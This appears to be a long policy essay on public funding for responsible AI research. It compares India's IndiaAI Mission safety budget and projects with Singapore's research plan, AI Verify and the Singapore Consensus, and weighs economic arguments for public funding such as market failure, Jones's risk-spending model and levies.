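Safe and trusted AI, India's budget heading for responsible AI projects, gets about $2.3 million over five years. The government set aside five times as much for overheads. It also awarded ₹988 crore to BharatGen, a group led by IIT Bombay that is building open-source language models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. That grant is 48 times the safety budget. Canada promised its AI safety institute about 15 times India's safety budget, also over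 five years, although research salaries are lower in India.

The 0.2 per cent figure may slightly understate the support, because safety teams can presumably also apply for the Mission's subsidised processors, and computing is one of the largest costs in this kind of research. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would still be a very small part of the programme.

### How the ministry chose 13 projects

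The ministry picks the themes and invites universities, companies and civil society groups to propose projects. In October 2024 it announced one winner for each of eight themes. Picking one per theme produced a broad set of projects, but a strong proposal in a popular theme could lose while a weaker one won elsewhere.

Inshorts' *Govt selects 8 responsible AI projects under IndiaAI mission*, a short news digest, says that round drew more than 2,000 proposals. If that is right, about one in 250 succeeded. The Press Information Bureau (2025) reported that in the second round a committee of outside experts and other interested parties helped assess more than 400 proposals and chose five. Responsible AI UK, by comparison, funded about one proposal in sixteen.

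The ministry's lists give no amounts for individual projects. If the 13 winners shared the entire ₹20.46 crore equally, each would get about $180,000. The actual average must be lower, because the same budget also has to pay for India's safety institute.

Several projects deal with bias. The National Institute of Technology in Raipur is working on bias in health care systems, and IIT Roorkee is generating synthetic data, artificial records that fill gaps in real data. For example, a diagnostic model trained mostly on patients in big cities might do badly in villages. Artificial records of rural patients could help, but they could also make the model less accurate if the few real records they imitate are unrepresentative.

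IIT Jodhpur leads a project on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without the expense of retraining it from scratch. One method is to train the model a little further to make it worse at reproducing the unwanted material, while checking that it still does everything else well. It is hard to prove that the material is gone, because a model may refuse a direct question but still give the answer when someone rewords the question or briefly retrains the model.

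The second round added deepfake detection. IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras are building a detector called Saakshya, and another team is working on fake audio and video. Platforms could use both, since India now gives them as little as three hours to take down deepfakes. However, a detector trained on last year's fakes may miss those from a newer generator, so these tools will need money for updates long after the grants end.

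The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body that writes technical standards, is a partner in three of the eight first-round projects. This is one of the round's better features, because a fairness test that becomes part of a standard can reach companies that would never read the research. Another project, ParakhAI, will be open source and is meant to involve the people an algorithm affects in auditing it, much like PHAWM in Britain.

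### A safety institute made of cells

India's technology minister announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser described a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small centre within the IndiaAI Mission assigns work to universities, research bodies and companies. Each partner sets up its own "cell" for this work.

IndiaAI, the government unit that runs the Mission, invited partners to apply in May 2025 and later extended the deadline to 9 July. It said the institute would assign work according to each partner's expertise. The tasks are to develop tools and tests for reducing AI risks, write frameworks suited to India, train people and prepare the country for the next generation of AI systems.

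This design is cheap and quick to expand because a university cell already has an employer, a building and students. It also suits India, whose many languages require testers in many places. It is less suited to examining an unreleased frontier model. A developer might trust one government laboratory with its model but would be more reluctant to trust a dozen campuses and start-ups, and staff who also teach can't easily set aside their other work when a new model arrives.

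The institute has been slow to appear. IndiaAI wrote in its 2025 call that the institute "has been established", but in July 2026, a year after the call closed, the news agency ANI reported in *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) that it "is being established". That October, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that without one, other countries would decide what AI safety means for the developing world.

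The institute also seems to have come with no new funding. In March 2026, the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's report *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* still listed ₹20.46 crore for safe and trusted AI, the same amount as before the minister announced the institute. The committee took evidence over more than a year, so the figure could be out of date.

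### What India has spent

The same committee's review of the ministry's budget compares the Mission's plans with its spending. India's financial year runs from April to March, and the amounts are in ₹ crore:

| Year | Original budget | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 by 31 December 2025 |
| 2026–27 | 1,000.00 | – | – |

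In its first full year, the Mission spent 3.5 per cent of that year's original budget. By the end of 2025, nearly 22 months after the cabinet's approval, it had spent ₹276 crore in total, or 2.7 per cent of the headline figure. If the ministry spent all of the ₹800 crore and the ₹1,000 crore, the Mission would reach about 18 per cent by March 2027. To spend the rest, it would need more than four times this year's budget in each of the last two of its five years.

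The Mission's budget for 2026–27 seems to have been halved because the programme was underspending, although officials told Telecomlive (*AI plan collides with funding reality as budget halves outlay*) that the cut was part of a deliberate strategy. The ministry had asked for ₹2,000 crore again, and Business Standard (2026) lists low spending on the Mission early in the year among the reasons for cuts to the ministry's funds. A finance ministry has little reason to give more money to a programme that can't use what it has. According to ThePrint, the parliamentary committee blamed unrealistic budgets and late releases of funds.

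The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology does not break the spending down by component, so actual spending on safe and trusted AI is unknown. The ministry's target for 2025–26 was a framework for ethical AI and eight Indian tools. The ministry told the committee that it had met "many" of its targets across the Mission, but it is unclear whether these were among them.

### Singapore's research plan

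Singapore announced its National AI Research and Development Plan on 24 January 2026. The government will spend more than S$1 billion (about US$780 million) on public AI research from 2025 to 2030. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) divides the plan into fundamental research, applied research and talent. Responsible AI is one of four priorities for fundamental research, alongside resource-efficient AI, new methods and general-purpose AI.

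The ministry calls the money an "additional investment". It adds to an earlier round of more than S$500 million, but JTC's *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* says it comes from the country's general research plans for 2025 and 2030. Adding it to the 2025 plan's S$25 billion would therefore count some of it twice.

Responsible AI was a priority in Singapore before the new plan. The Civil Service College's *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore* traces this priority to a 2021–22 review by the National Research Foundation, which funds much of the country's science. In the new plan, responsible AI includes safeguards against AI's risks and ways to protect systems from exploitation, according to Mothership's *S'pore investing over S$1 billion in national AI research plan* (2026). It therefore overlaps with the work of Britain's AI Security Institute as well as with fairness research.

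There is no official figure for how much of Singapore's S$1 billion will go to responsible AI. The four priorities cover only one of the plan's three parts and need not receive equal amounts, so dividing the total by four would not give the share. Even 1 per cent would be S$10 million, roughly three times India's safety budget.

That evening, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* (2026) that new research centres in public institutions would work on "long-term, difficult questions", share their discoveries openly and collaborate with others in Singapore and abroad. To describe what success would look like, she pointed to a close-knit research community, a calendar of 40 events and 4,000 attendances at the government's AI hub. These are signs of an active field, but they don't show whether anyone has made an AI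 system safer.

### The safety institute and AI Verify

Singapore's government set up the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 with S$50 million, and made it the national AI Safety Institute in 2024. The S$50 million is the closest public figure for this work, but it also covers technologies such as private data sharing and predates the current S$1 billion plan, so it can't be used to calculate safety's share of that plan.

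Much of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's recent work concerns languages and agents. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak private data in English and in regional languages. They found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages. The institute also worked with its South Korean counterpart to test whether agents can complete routine office work without leaking data.

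Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI models, as a pilot in 2022 and released it as open-source software a year later. IMDA both regulates and promotes the country's digital industry. A company runs the toolkit on its own model with its own test data and gets a report it can show to customers or regulators.

AI Verify covers eleven principles but has technical tests for only three: fairness, robustness and explainability. For the others, such as accountability and human oversight, staff answer a checklist and supply documents as evidence.

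Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications, and its test data include 200 qualified women and 200 qualified men. If the model rejects 30 of the women and 16 of the men, it wrongly turns down 15 per cent of the women and 8 per cent of the men. AI Verify's fairness test calculates this gap. Its robustness test alters the inputs slightly and measures how much worse the model performs, and its explainability test estimates which facts about an applicant influenced the result most. AI Verify does not set a pass mark, so the company still has to decide whether a gap of seven percentage points is acceptable.

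Early users included Google, Microsoft, Meta, the bank DBS and Singapore Airlines. The original toolkit was built for models that classify or predict things from tables and images, and could not test a chatbot. In 2024, Singapore added a second toolkit, Project Moonshot, for large language models.

In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants learned that general benchmarks were a poor guide to whether a particular application was safe, and that companies seldom had suitable test data ready. Testers often had to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. They could use one AI model to grade another, but only if people checked the grading carefully.

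These lessons are useful to anyone who buys or sells AI testing, but they do not show how often AI applications fail, because the organisations volunteered and each tested something different. Using AI Verify is also voluntary, and a company can withhold an unfavourable report.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has had more international influence through a meeting it held on 26 April 2025. Over 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries gathered to agree on which AI safety problems most need research. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, groups the problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The participants said they would revise it.

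In January 2026 Teo was still considering whether a second meeting was needed. It took place on 18–19 May. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

The main change is a fourth group of problems, societal resilience. It covers how society can detect, withstand and recover from failures and misuse, for example by patching weaknesses in critical infrastructure faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The contributors added it because the growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention was not enough. They also gave more attention to models that recognise tests, AI systems that oversee other AI systems, and downloadable models, which they estimated to be 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models.

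A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. One, least privilege, means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task, so an agent that books travel cannot read the payroll. Another is interruptibility, the ability to stop an agent while it is working. Companies can already apply some of the ten with existing tools, but Bengio and colleagues say that systems in which many agents interact still need research.

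The range of contributors is perhaps the most impressive part. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, people from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, and an official from India's technology ministry. Few other groups bring these people together, because China does not belong to the international network of safety institutes. However, they all took part as individuals, and no government or company promised to fund any of the listed work.

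IMDA supplied most of the secretariat. This is an inexpensive way for a small country to influence what researchers elsewhere work on, and it fits Singapore's aim of attracting AI companies. It is harder to tell whether research funders follow the priorities, because many of the problems were already popular.

### Working beside the builders

The best argument for putting responsible AI inside an industrial programme is that some safety work has to happen before a model is trained. Bengio and colleagues say that filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the safeguard that users find hardest to remove from a downloadable model. India and Singapore both fund such models. India has BharatGen, and Singapore has funded SEA-LION and MERaLiON, two model families for Southeast Asian languages. A researcher who works alongside the developers can suggest a filter before training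 starts, whereas one with a separate university grant may first see the model when it is released.

Singapore has better conditions than India for building responsible AI into an industrial programme. Its new research centres will complement more than 70 company AI centres, according to EDB's *OpenAI, Nvidia and KPMG among major firms*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all opened or planned offices there. UKRI is trying a similar approach in Britain by asking all its AI projects to work responsibly.

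But model developers do not necessarily use the tools that safety researchers in the same programme produce. The same 2026 report concludes that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not help much without stronger incentives to adopt them. A government that funds models can provide such an incentive. India could, for instance, withhold the last instalment of each model grant until the team has tested its model for bias with a tool from the safety projects. It is unclear whether any of the model teams uses these tools now.

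Safety was a low priority in India's AI Mission from the beginning, even though money was not short. In 2025–26 the government cut the Mission's budget by ₹1,200 crore partway through the year because the ministry was not spending it. That cut was almost 60 times the entire five-year safety budget, which has stayed the same on paper. India's experience therefore only partly fits the usual argument against embedding safety in an industrial programme, which is that safety is cut first when money is short.

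The Mission's industrial side has also moved faster. By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 Indian models to support, the top of its target range, and had approved 9.3 million hours of subsidised processor time for 237 projects, as ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The safety institute was not yet in place. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) counted 11 mentions of AI in that year's budget speech, all about uses such as farming, education and public services.

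Embedding responsible AI in an industrial programme also makes neglect harder to notice. Singapore could cut responsible AI to almost nothing without changing any published number, and India could do much the same because its accounts show spending only for the Mission as a whole. Publishing actual spending on each component would fix this at almost no cost. India could also afford a larger safety budget, since five times the current amount would be no more than the government has set aside for overheads.

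## Why governments say the public should pay

Whether India should spend more on safe AI, or Britain less, depends on why taxpayers should fund this research at all. The companies that build frontier models could afford it, and they profit from the results. Governments give five main reasons for paying anyway: private firms do too little of the research, companies should not judge their own products, people adopt AI faster when they trust it, national security requires the research, and the market neglects some people and countries.

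### Too little research from private firms

A market failure occurs when private firms, left alone, supply too little of something valuable or too much of something harmful. AI could involve both. Suppose a company spends £10 million on a method that stops models from helping to design a virus. If it publishes the method, its rivals can use it without paying. If it keeps the method secret, the rivals' models stay dangerous, and if one of them helps someone start an epidemic, the public suffers nearly all the harm. Companies that consider only their own costs and revenue will therefore do less of this research than the public needs, so the government should pay for more.

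*The relationship between public and private R&D funding* (2020), an Oxford Economics study for the British government, argues that the amount of research in general would be "considerably less than optimal" if left to the market. UKRI plans to "address market failures to accelerate adoption", so it treats too little use of AI as a market failure, as well as too little safety.

The premises are sound, but they do not apply to all safety research. A bank will not buy a chatbot that leaks its customers' data, so developers already have a commercial reason to prevent leaks. They have much less reason to study harm to people who are not their customers, or disasters too rare to affect sales. The market-failure argument is strongest for research on those subjects, but it does not establish how much to spend.

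### Where the £8 comes from

The British government uses an average to show that public research pays. DSIT introduced its research budgets, including the AI Security Institute's £240 million over four years, with the claim that each public pound attracts £2 of private research and yields £8 of net benefit in the long run. In *The value of public R&D* (2025), the department explains how it reached the figure:

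1. **Direct effect.** Frontier Economics' *Returns to Public R&D* (2024) compares public research spending with productivity growth in 40 British industries from 1998 to 2019. On average, £100 million of public research raised the private sector's annual output by up to £40 million six years later.
2. **Private money.** Oxford Economics estimated that £1 of public research leads companies to spend 41p to 74p more on their own research in the same year, and £1.96 to £2.34 more over about 15 years.
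3. **Return on the private money.** DSIT assumes that each of those private pounds earns the company 20p a year and the rest of the economy another 20p.
4. **Total.** DSIT adds up the benefits over 60 years. It assumes that they fade as ideas become outdated, counts later benefits for less than earlier ones, and allows for what companies could have earned by investing elsewhere.

If benefits fade by 5 per cent a year, as DSIT assumes, and the discount rate is 3.5 per cent, the direct effect is worth about £3.90 per pound. Much of the £8 therefore depends on the private research that follows public funding.

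DSIT says the £8 average applies only to large, diverse portfolios that represent the full range of British civil research, and that officials should not use it to work out the return on a single programme. That rules out using the average to estimate that the institute's £240 million would lead to £480 million of private research and £1.92 billion of net benefit.

An average return of £8 per pound can hide large differences between programmes. The average would be the same if one programme in ten returned £80 per pound and the other nine returned nothing. Frontier Economics warns that some research has little or no benefit, and that its estimate may be too high because of errors in the data or other influences on productivity. Earlier work put the return at about 20 per cent rather than 40, and most of the difference seems to come from revisions to official statistics.

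The institute can also prevent harm without making any industry more productive, for example when its testers find a weakness and a company fixes it before anyone uses it to attack a hospital. DSIT lists this work among the benefits it could not include in the £8. The return on this work might be far above the average, or close to zero if the company would have found the weakness anyway.

British rules do not require a figure like this. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the official guide to judging proposals, tells officials to consider costs and benefits they cannot express in money, as well as risk and uncertainty. In its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), the Treasury promised to "clamp down on the over-emphasis" on benefit-cost ratios.

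### What the money adds

Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the public money. Public research can encourage companies to do more of their own, for instance by making a discovery they can build on. It can also displace private research. According to Oxford Economics, this happens when governments bid up the wages of scarce researchers, or when companies use public money for projects they would have paid for themselves.

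The evidence on research as a whole suggests that public research draws in private investment instead of displacing it. A study in The Economic Journal found that it can have this effect, according to the University of Southampton's *Public research and development money unlocks lasting economic growth* (2026). But Oxford Economics could not find reliable differences even between broad industrial sectors, so its average is a poor guide to a field as small as AI safety.

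AI safety has few experts, and companies pay them very well. If the British institute hires an engineer who would otherwise have tested models at Anthropic, the government gains a test that does not depend on the company, but the total amount of testing barely changes. A grant that brings a mathematician into AI safety from another field probably increases the total amount of safety work, though the other field loses a mathematician. Judged by how much safety work it adds, the Alignment Project's search for game theorists and complexity theorists looks like a better use of money than recruiting from the companies. The map of police AI tools also does well by this measure, since no company had a reason to make it.

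### Jones's model of how much to spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, tried to work out how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. His paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts with the value that American agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000.

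In the model, people divide their income between consumption, *c*, and spending on reducing the risk, *x*. They choose the division that makes this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction people get from consuming now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of the rest of their lives if they survive, and β reduces that value because it lies in the future. More spending means less consumption today but a better chance of having a future. The risk falls with spending in this way:

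δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, N is the number of people, and α measures how effective the spending is. Each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before. People should keep spending until the last dollar's benefit equals the value of the consumption they give up for it.

Jones first makes a rough estimate. The best level of spending, as a share of consumption, equals the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of a life in years of consumption. If 1 per cent more spending cuts the risk by 0.01 per cent, the risk is 1 per cent, and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, the best level is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent of consumption.

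For the full calculation, he assumes a 1 per cent risk that materialises once, after ten years. Money could remove half of it, and spending a whole year's national output would remove half of that removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. The model then recommends spending 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
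|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money could remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money could remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
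| The risk comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The risk comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

People should spend less when spending achieves little, because they get less for it, but they also need to spend less when it is very effective.

Jones also ran the model ten million times with random inputs, including risks from zero to 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent of GDP in about 65 per cent of the runs. In 33 per cent of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

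Under the model's baseline assumptions, the first dollar buys roughly three dollars' worth of lower risk. If spending could remove only a fifth as much risk, the first dollar would buy 60 cents' worth, and the best budget would drop to zero. Nobody has measured how much of the risk spending can remove, so the model is more useful for identifying which facts matter than for setting a budget.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a different model and also arrive at a large figure. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, even if the risk is about 1 per cent. This is weak confirmation because they too have to assume the size of the risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises work like Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining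 its incentives.

Jones does not say who should spend the money. Britain has about a fifth of the American population, so if a dollar buys Americans three dollars' worth of safety, it buys Britons only about 60 cents' worth at the same value per life. Jones does not make this calculation, but it follows from his numbers. A British government that counted only British lives would leave the spending to others, as a company would, which is an argument for countries to share the cost.

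### Judges who do not sell the product

Governments also argue that testers should be independent of the company. A company earns money by releasing a model, so its own testers may face pressure to pass it. Outsiders cannot check the result without access and expertise. On this view, the public should pay someone who does not profit from the release to test the model. Rishi Sunak made the same point in his remark about companies marking their own homework.

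The last step needs more support, because independent testers do not have to be publicly funded. Charities already fund some of them, and a government could make companies pay into a common fund that chooses the testers. Public laboratories can, however, use secret intelligence about weapons and attackers, an advantage that is hard for other testers to match. The case for public testers is therefore strongest for biological weapons and hacking, and weaker for checking the accuracy of a chatbot's tax advice.

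Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* calls independent oversight essential because the public has little trust in government or companies. If that is right, a laboratory inside a ministry addresses only the distrust of companies. The American testing centre, for example, is independent of the companies but not of the White House.

### Trust, adoption and growth

When Britain opened a £5 million fund for AI security research in 2025, Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, said systems had to be "secure, resilient, and trusted" if AI was to fulfil its potential. Government Technology also quotes her as saying the research would remove "barriers to adoption". She argues that research makes AI safer, that people will trust and therefore use safer AI more, and that wider use brings growth.

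Some evidence links trust in AI with its use. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, calls trust a "robust antecedent" of adoption. But it notes that most studies of this kind measure trust only once, which makes it hard to tell whether trust or adoption came first. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports a consistent link between familiarity with AI and trust in it, so using AI may cause people to trust it.

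People also use AI without trusting it. A survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found that 66 per cent used AI regularly but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. At least a fifth of respondents therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. Some may have had little choice. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) lists convenience, an employer's instructions and a lack of alternatives among the reasons besides trust that people use a technology.

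*Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compares the EU countries with the highest and lowest use of generative AI. In 2025, 48.4 per cent of Danes had used it in the previous three months, against 17.8 per cent of Romanians. Yet Romanians trusted AI slightly more, scoring it an average of 4.1 out of 7 against 3.8 in Denmark. Digital skills and opportunities to use AI at work or in education seem to explain the gap in use better than trust does. Two countries are too few to settle the question, and the Romanian trust survey over-represented young, urban and educated people. But Danish surveys point the same way. Private use of generative AI rose from 33 to 62 per cent between October 2023 and December 2025, while an index of trust in AI was only 0.41 in late 2025.

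The evidence that public programmes raise trust is weaker still. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.67 (where 1 is a perfect match) between trusting AI and believing that regulation is adequate, and of 0.45 between using AI and the same belief. But 83 per cent of respondents did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. Most of them were probably judging regulation from a general impression of their government, and a research programme is even less visible than a law.

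*Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of people in Australia said they would use AI more if it had strong rules. That figure reflects what people expect to do, and it concerns rules, not research. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025) ranks India first among 25 countries, with 89 per cent of adults trusting their country to regulate AI. India had spent very little on AI safety by then. Neither survey compares trust before and after a government funded a programme.

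Trust from another source can have the same effect. *Conditional Values* (2026) cites an experiment on content moderation in which people who distrusted other humans were sometimes more willing to trust AI.

More trust is not always better, either. In the Melbourne survey, 66 per cent of people relied on AI's answers without checking them, and 56 per cent had made mistakes at work because of AI. Good research can reduce trust by exposing a faulty tool, and openness about using AI can reduce it too. Lucau and colleagues cite 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI. A better goal is for people to trust AI as much as it deserves, but that will not always increase growth.

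### Security and standards

Ministers also present this research as part of national defence. Advanced models can help attackers, the government knows more than any company about who those attackers are, and protecting the country's networks benefits people whether or not they pay. Taxpayers should therefore fund the work, as they fund the army. This is a strong argument for testing models' hacking abilities, even if AI adoption does not rise. It gives little reason to fund research on bias, as Britain showed when it narrowed its institute's remit in 2025.

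The security argument also conflicts with the market-failure argument. One reason for public funding is that everyone can use published safety knowledge, but a security agency has good reasons to keep some of its findings secret. A government that relies on both arguments needs to decide which results to share.

Governments argue that countries with expertise get to write the standards that others follow, which helps their companies and spreads their values. UKRI wants Britain to be among the "co-leaders on global standards for safer, greener AI" by 2031. Research can shape a standard, as the Bangor project on artificial empathy did. But countries cannot all lead, and when one gains influence, another may lose it. For everyone else, the benefit depends on whether the standard is good, regardless of which country paid for it.

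### People the market neglects

Companies build first for customers who can pay, so people who have little money or speak a rare language wait longest. If governments think those people should benefit too, they have to pay for some of the work. UKRI promises researchers across Britain "equitable access to AI tools, data and infrastructure", and António Guterres makes a similar case for poorer countries. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 76 per cent of people worried about disadvantage from unequal access to AI.

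If a health chatbot in a language with 200,000 speakers cost $600,000, and each speaker could afford to pay $1 for it, no company would build it, because it would lose $400,000. The chatbot might still save more than $600,000 by reducing wasted journeys to clinics and late treatment. Even if it did not, a government could reasonably decide that these people should have the same service as everyone else, which is a judgement about fairness that economic evidence alone cannot settle.

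This reason supports spending on access more clearly than spending on safety, and it may not favour research. If Romanians use AI less because they lack digital skills, as Lucau and colleagues' figures suggest, training could help them more than a new model. The case for research is stronger for languages in which existing safeguards work poorly, since private companies are unlikely to test them in those languages.

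### A levy or liability instead of taxes

One objection to all five reasons is that the companies should pay. Liability would make a company pay for the harm its products cause, which would give it a reason to prevent harm before selling them. This suits damage that a court can trace and a company can afford, such as losses from a faulty loan model. It works less well for a catastrophe, because a company worth £100 billion that caused £1 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it. Liability also gives a company no reason to share what it learns with rivals.

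The other way is a levy. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. The rate would not need to be high. If companies sold £50 billion of AI services a year in a country, a 0.2 per cent levy would raise £100 million.

The design of a levy would affect who bears the cost. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that uses 50 per cent of its computing power to develop stronger models, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers. Using more for safety would mean reducing service to customers or slowing the development of stronger models. Slower development gives safety researchers more time, but it also delays the benefits of better models for customers.

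In Gan's baseline, shifting computing from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger is lower to begin with. He presents these as results of his assumptions, not forecasts. Taking the computing from customers is the smaller sacrifice if they will get most of it back once development is finished. Otherwise, it makes sense to slow development as well. A tax on sales would fall mainly on customers, while a tax on chips would make both serving customers and developing AI more expensive.

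A levy has weaknesses. Gan cites work showing that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk, because a company that believes its model is safe may pay and carry on. Voluntary funding is even less reliable. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligence, but outsiders cannot enforce such a promise without seeing how a company uses its computers.

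The case for a levy is good, particularly for testing, where the companies create the need for the work. But a levy only changes where the money comes from. A government still has to collect the money, choose the research and keep the companies from controlling the results. A new levy also takes time to pass, and until then there may be no independent research without public money.

### Help for companies and faster AI

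Critics can also object that public programmes subsidise AI companies. When the British institute finds a weakness in a model and tells the developer how to fix it, the public benefits, but the developer also gets free expert advice that it might have paid for. A compulsory fee, fixed in advance and unaffected by the result, would deal with this. Britain cannot easily charge one while testing is voluntary, because companies could avoid it by declining to be tested. Grants for work that no developer would buy, such as the police map, are much less open to this objection.

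Some safety research may make AI more powerful. A method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which brings in revenue for training the next one. Gan accepts that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities and that outsiders find it hard to tell it from capabilities research. In his model, committing to a fixed share of safety research before knowing how well it works has little downside, except when that research also speeds up development.

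Funders can reduce this effect by choosing which subjects to fund. Research on how a hospital can recover from an attack does not make a model more capable, and neither does most testing. Funders could also ask applicants how their results might speed up development. But a government that funds safety research to increase AI adoption may regard more useful models as a bonus, so it has little reason to ask.

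### Small sums and a broad label

The sums look tiny beside private spending on AI and Jones's recommendations. Britain's economy produces roughly £3 trillion a year, and one per cent of that is £30 billion, 500 times the £60 million a year the government first planned for its institute.

Small budgets can still be worthwhile, because testing a model costs far less than training it. If the first pounds spent remove the most risk, as Jones assumes, a small budget is a reason to spend more. That assumption may fail for very small budgets, because a team that cannot afford engineers and computing power may be unable to test a frontier model at all. The objection is therefore stronger against India's safety budget than against Britain's.

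The remaining objection is that "responsible AI" is just an appealing name for ordinary industrial policy. Responsible AI is one of six priorities in UKRI's AI strategy, which is mainly about growth. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on public values and algorithms, makes a similar complaint about the EU's AI Continent Action Plan. AlgoSoc counted 62 mentions of innovation in the plan's 25 pages, while fundamental rights and public values came up only in connection with the AI Act.

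Officials may talk about growth because it persuades finance ministries, but that language does not determine what researchers do with the money. A fairer test is whether a programme funds work that could produce evidence against a product or a government's own plans. Responsible AI UK met this test when it funded research on police AI while the Home Office was trying to expand its use, though its banana project would not meet it.
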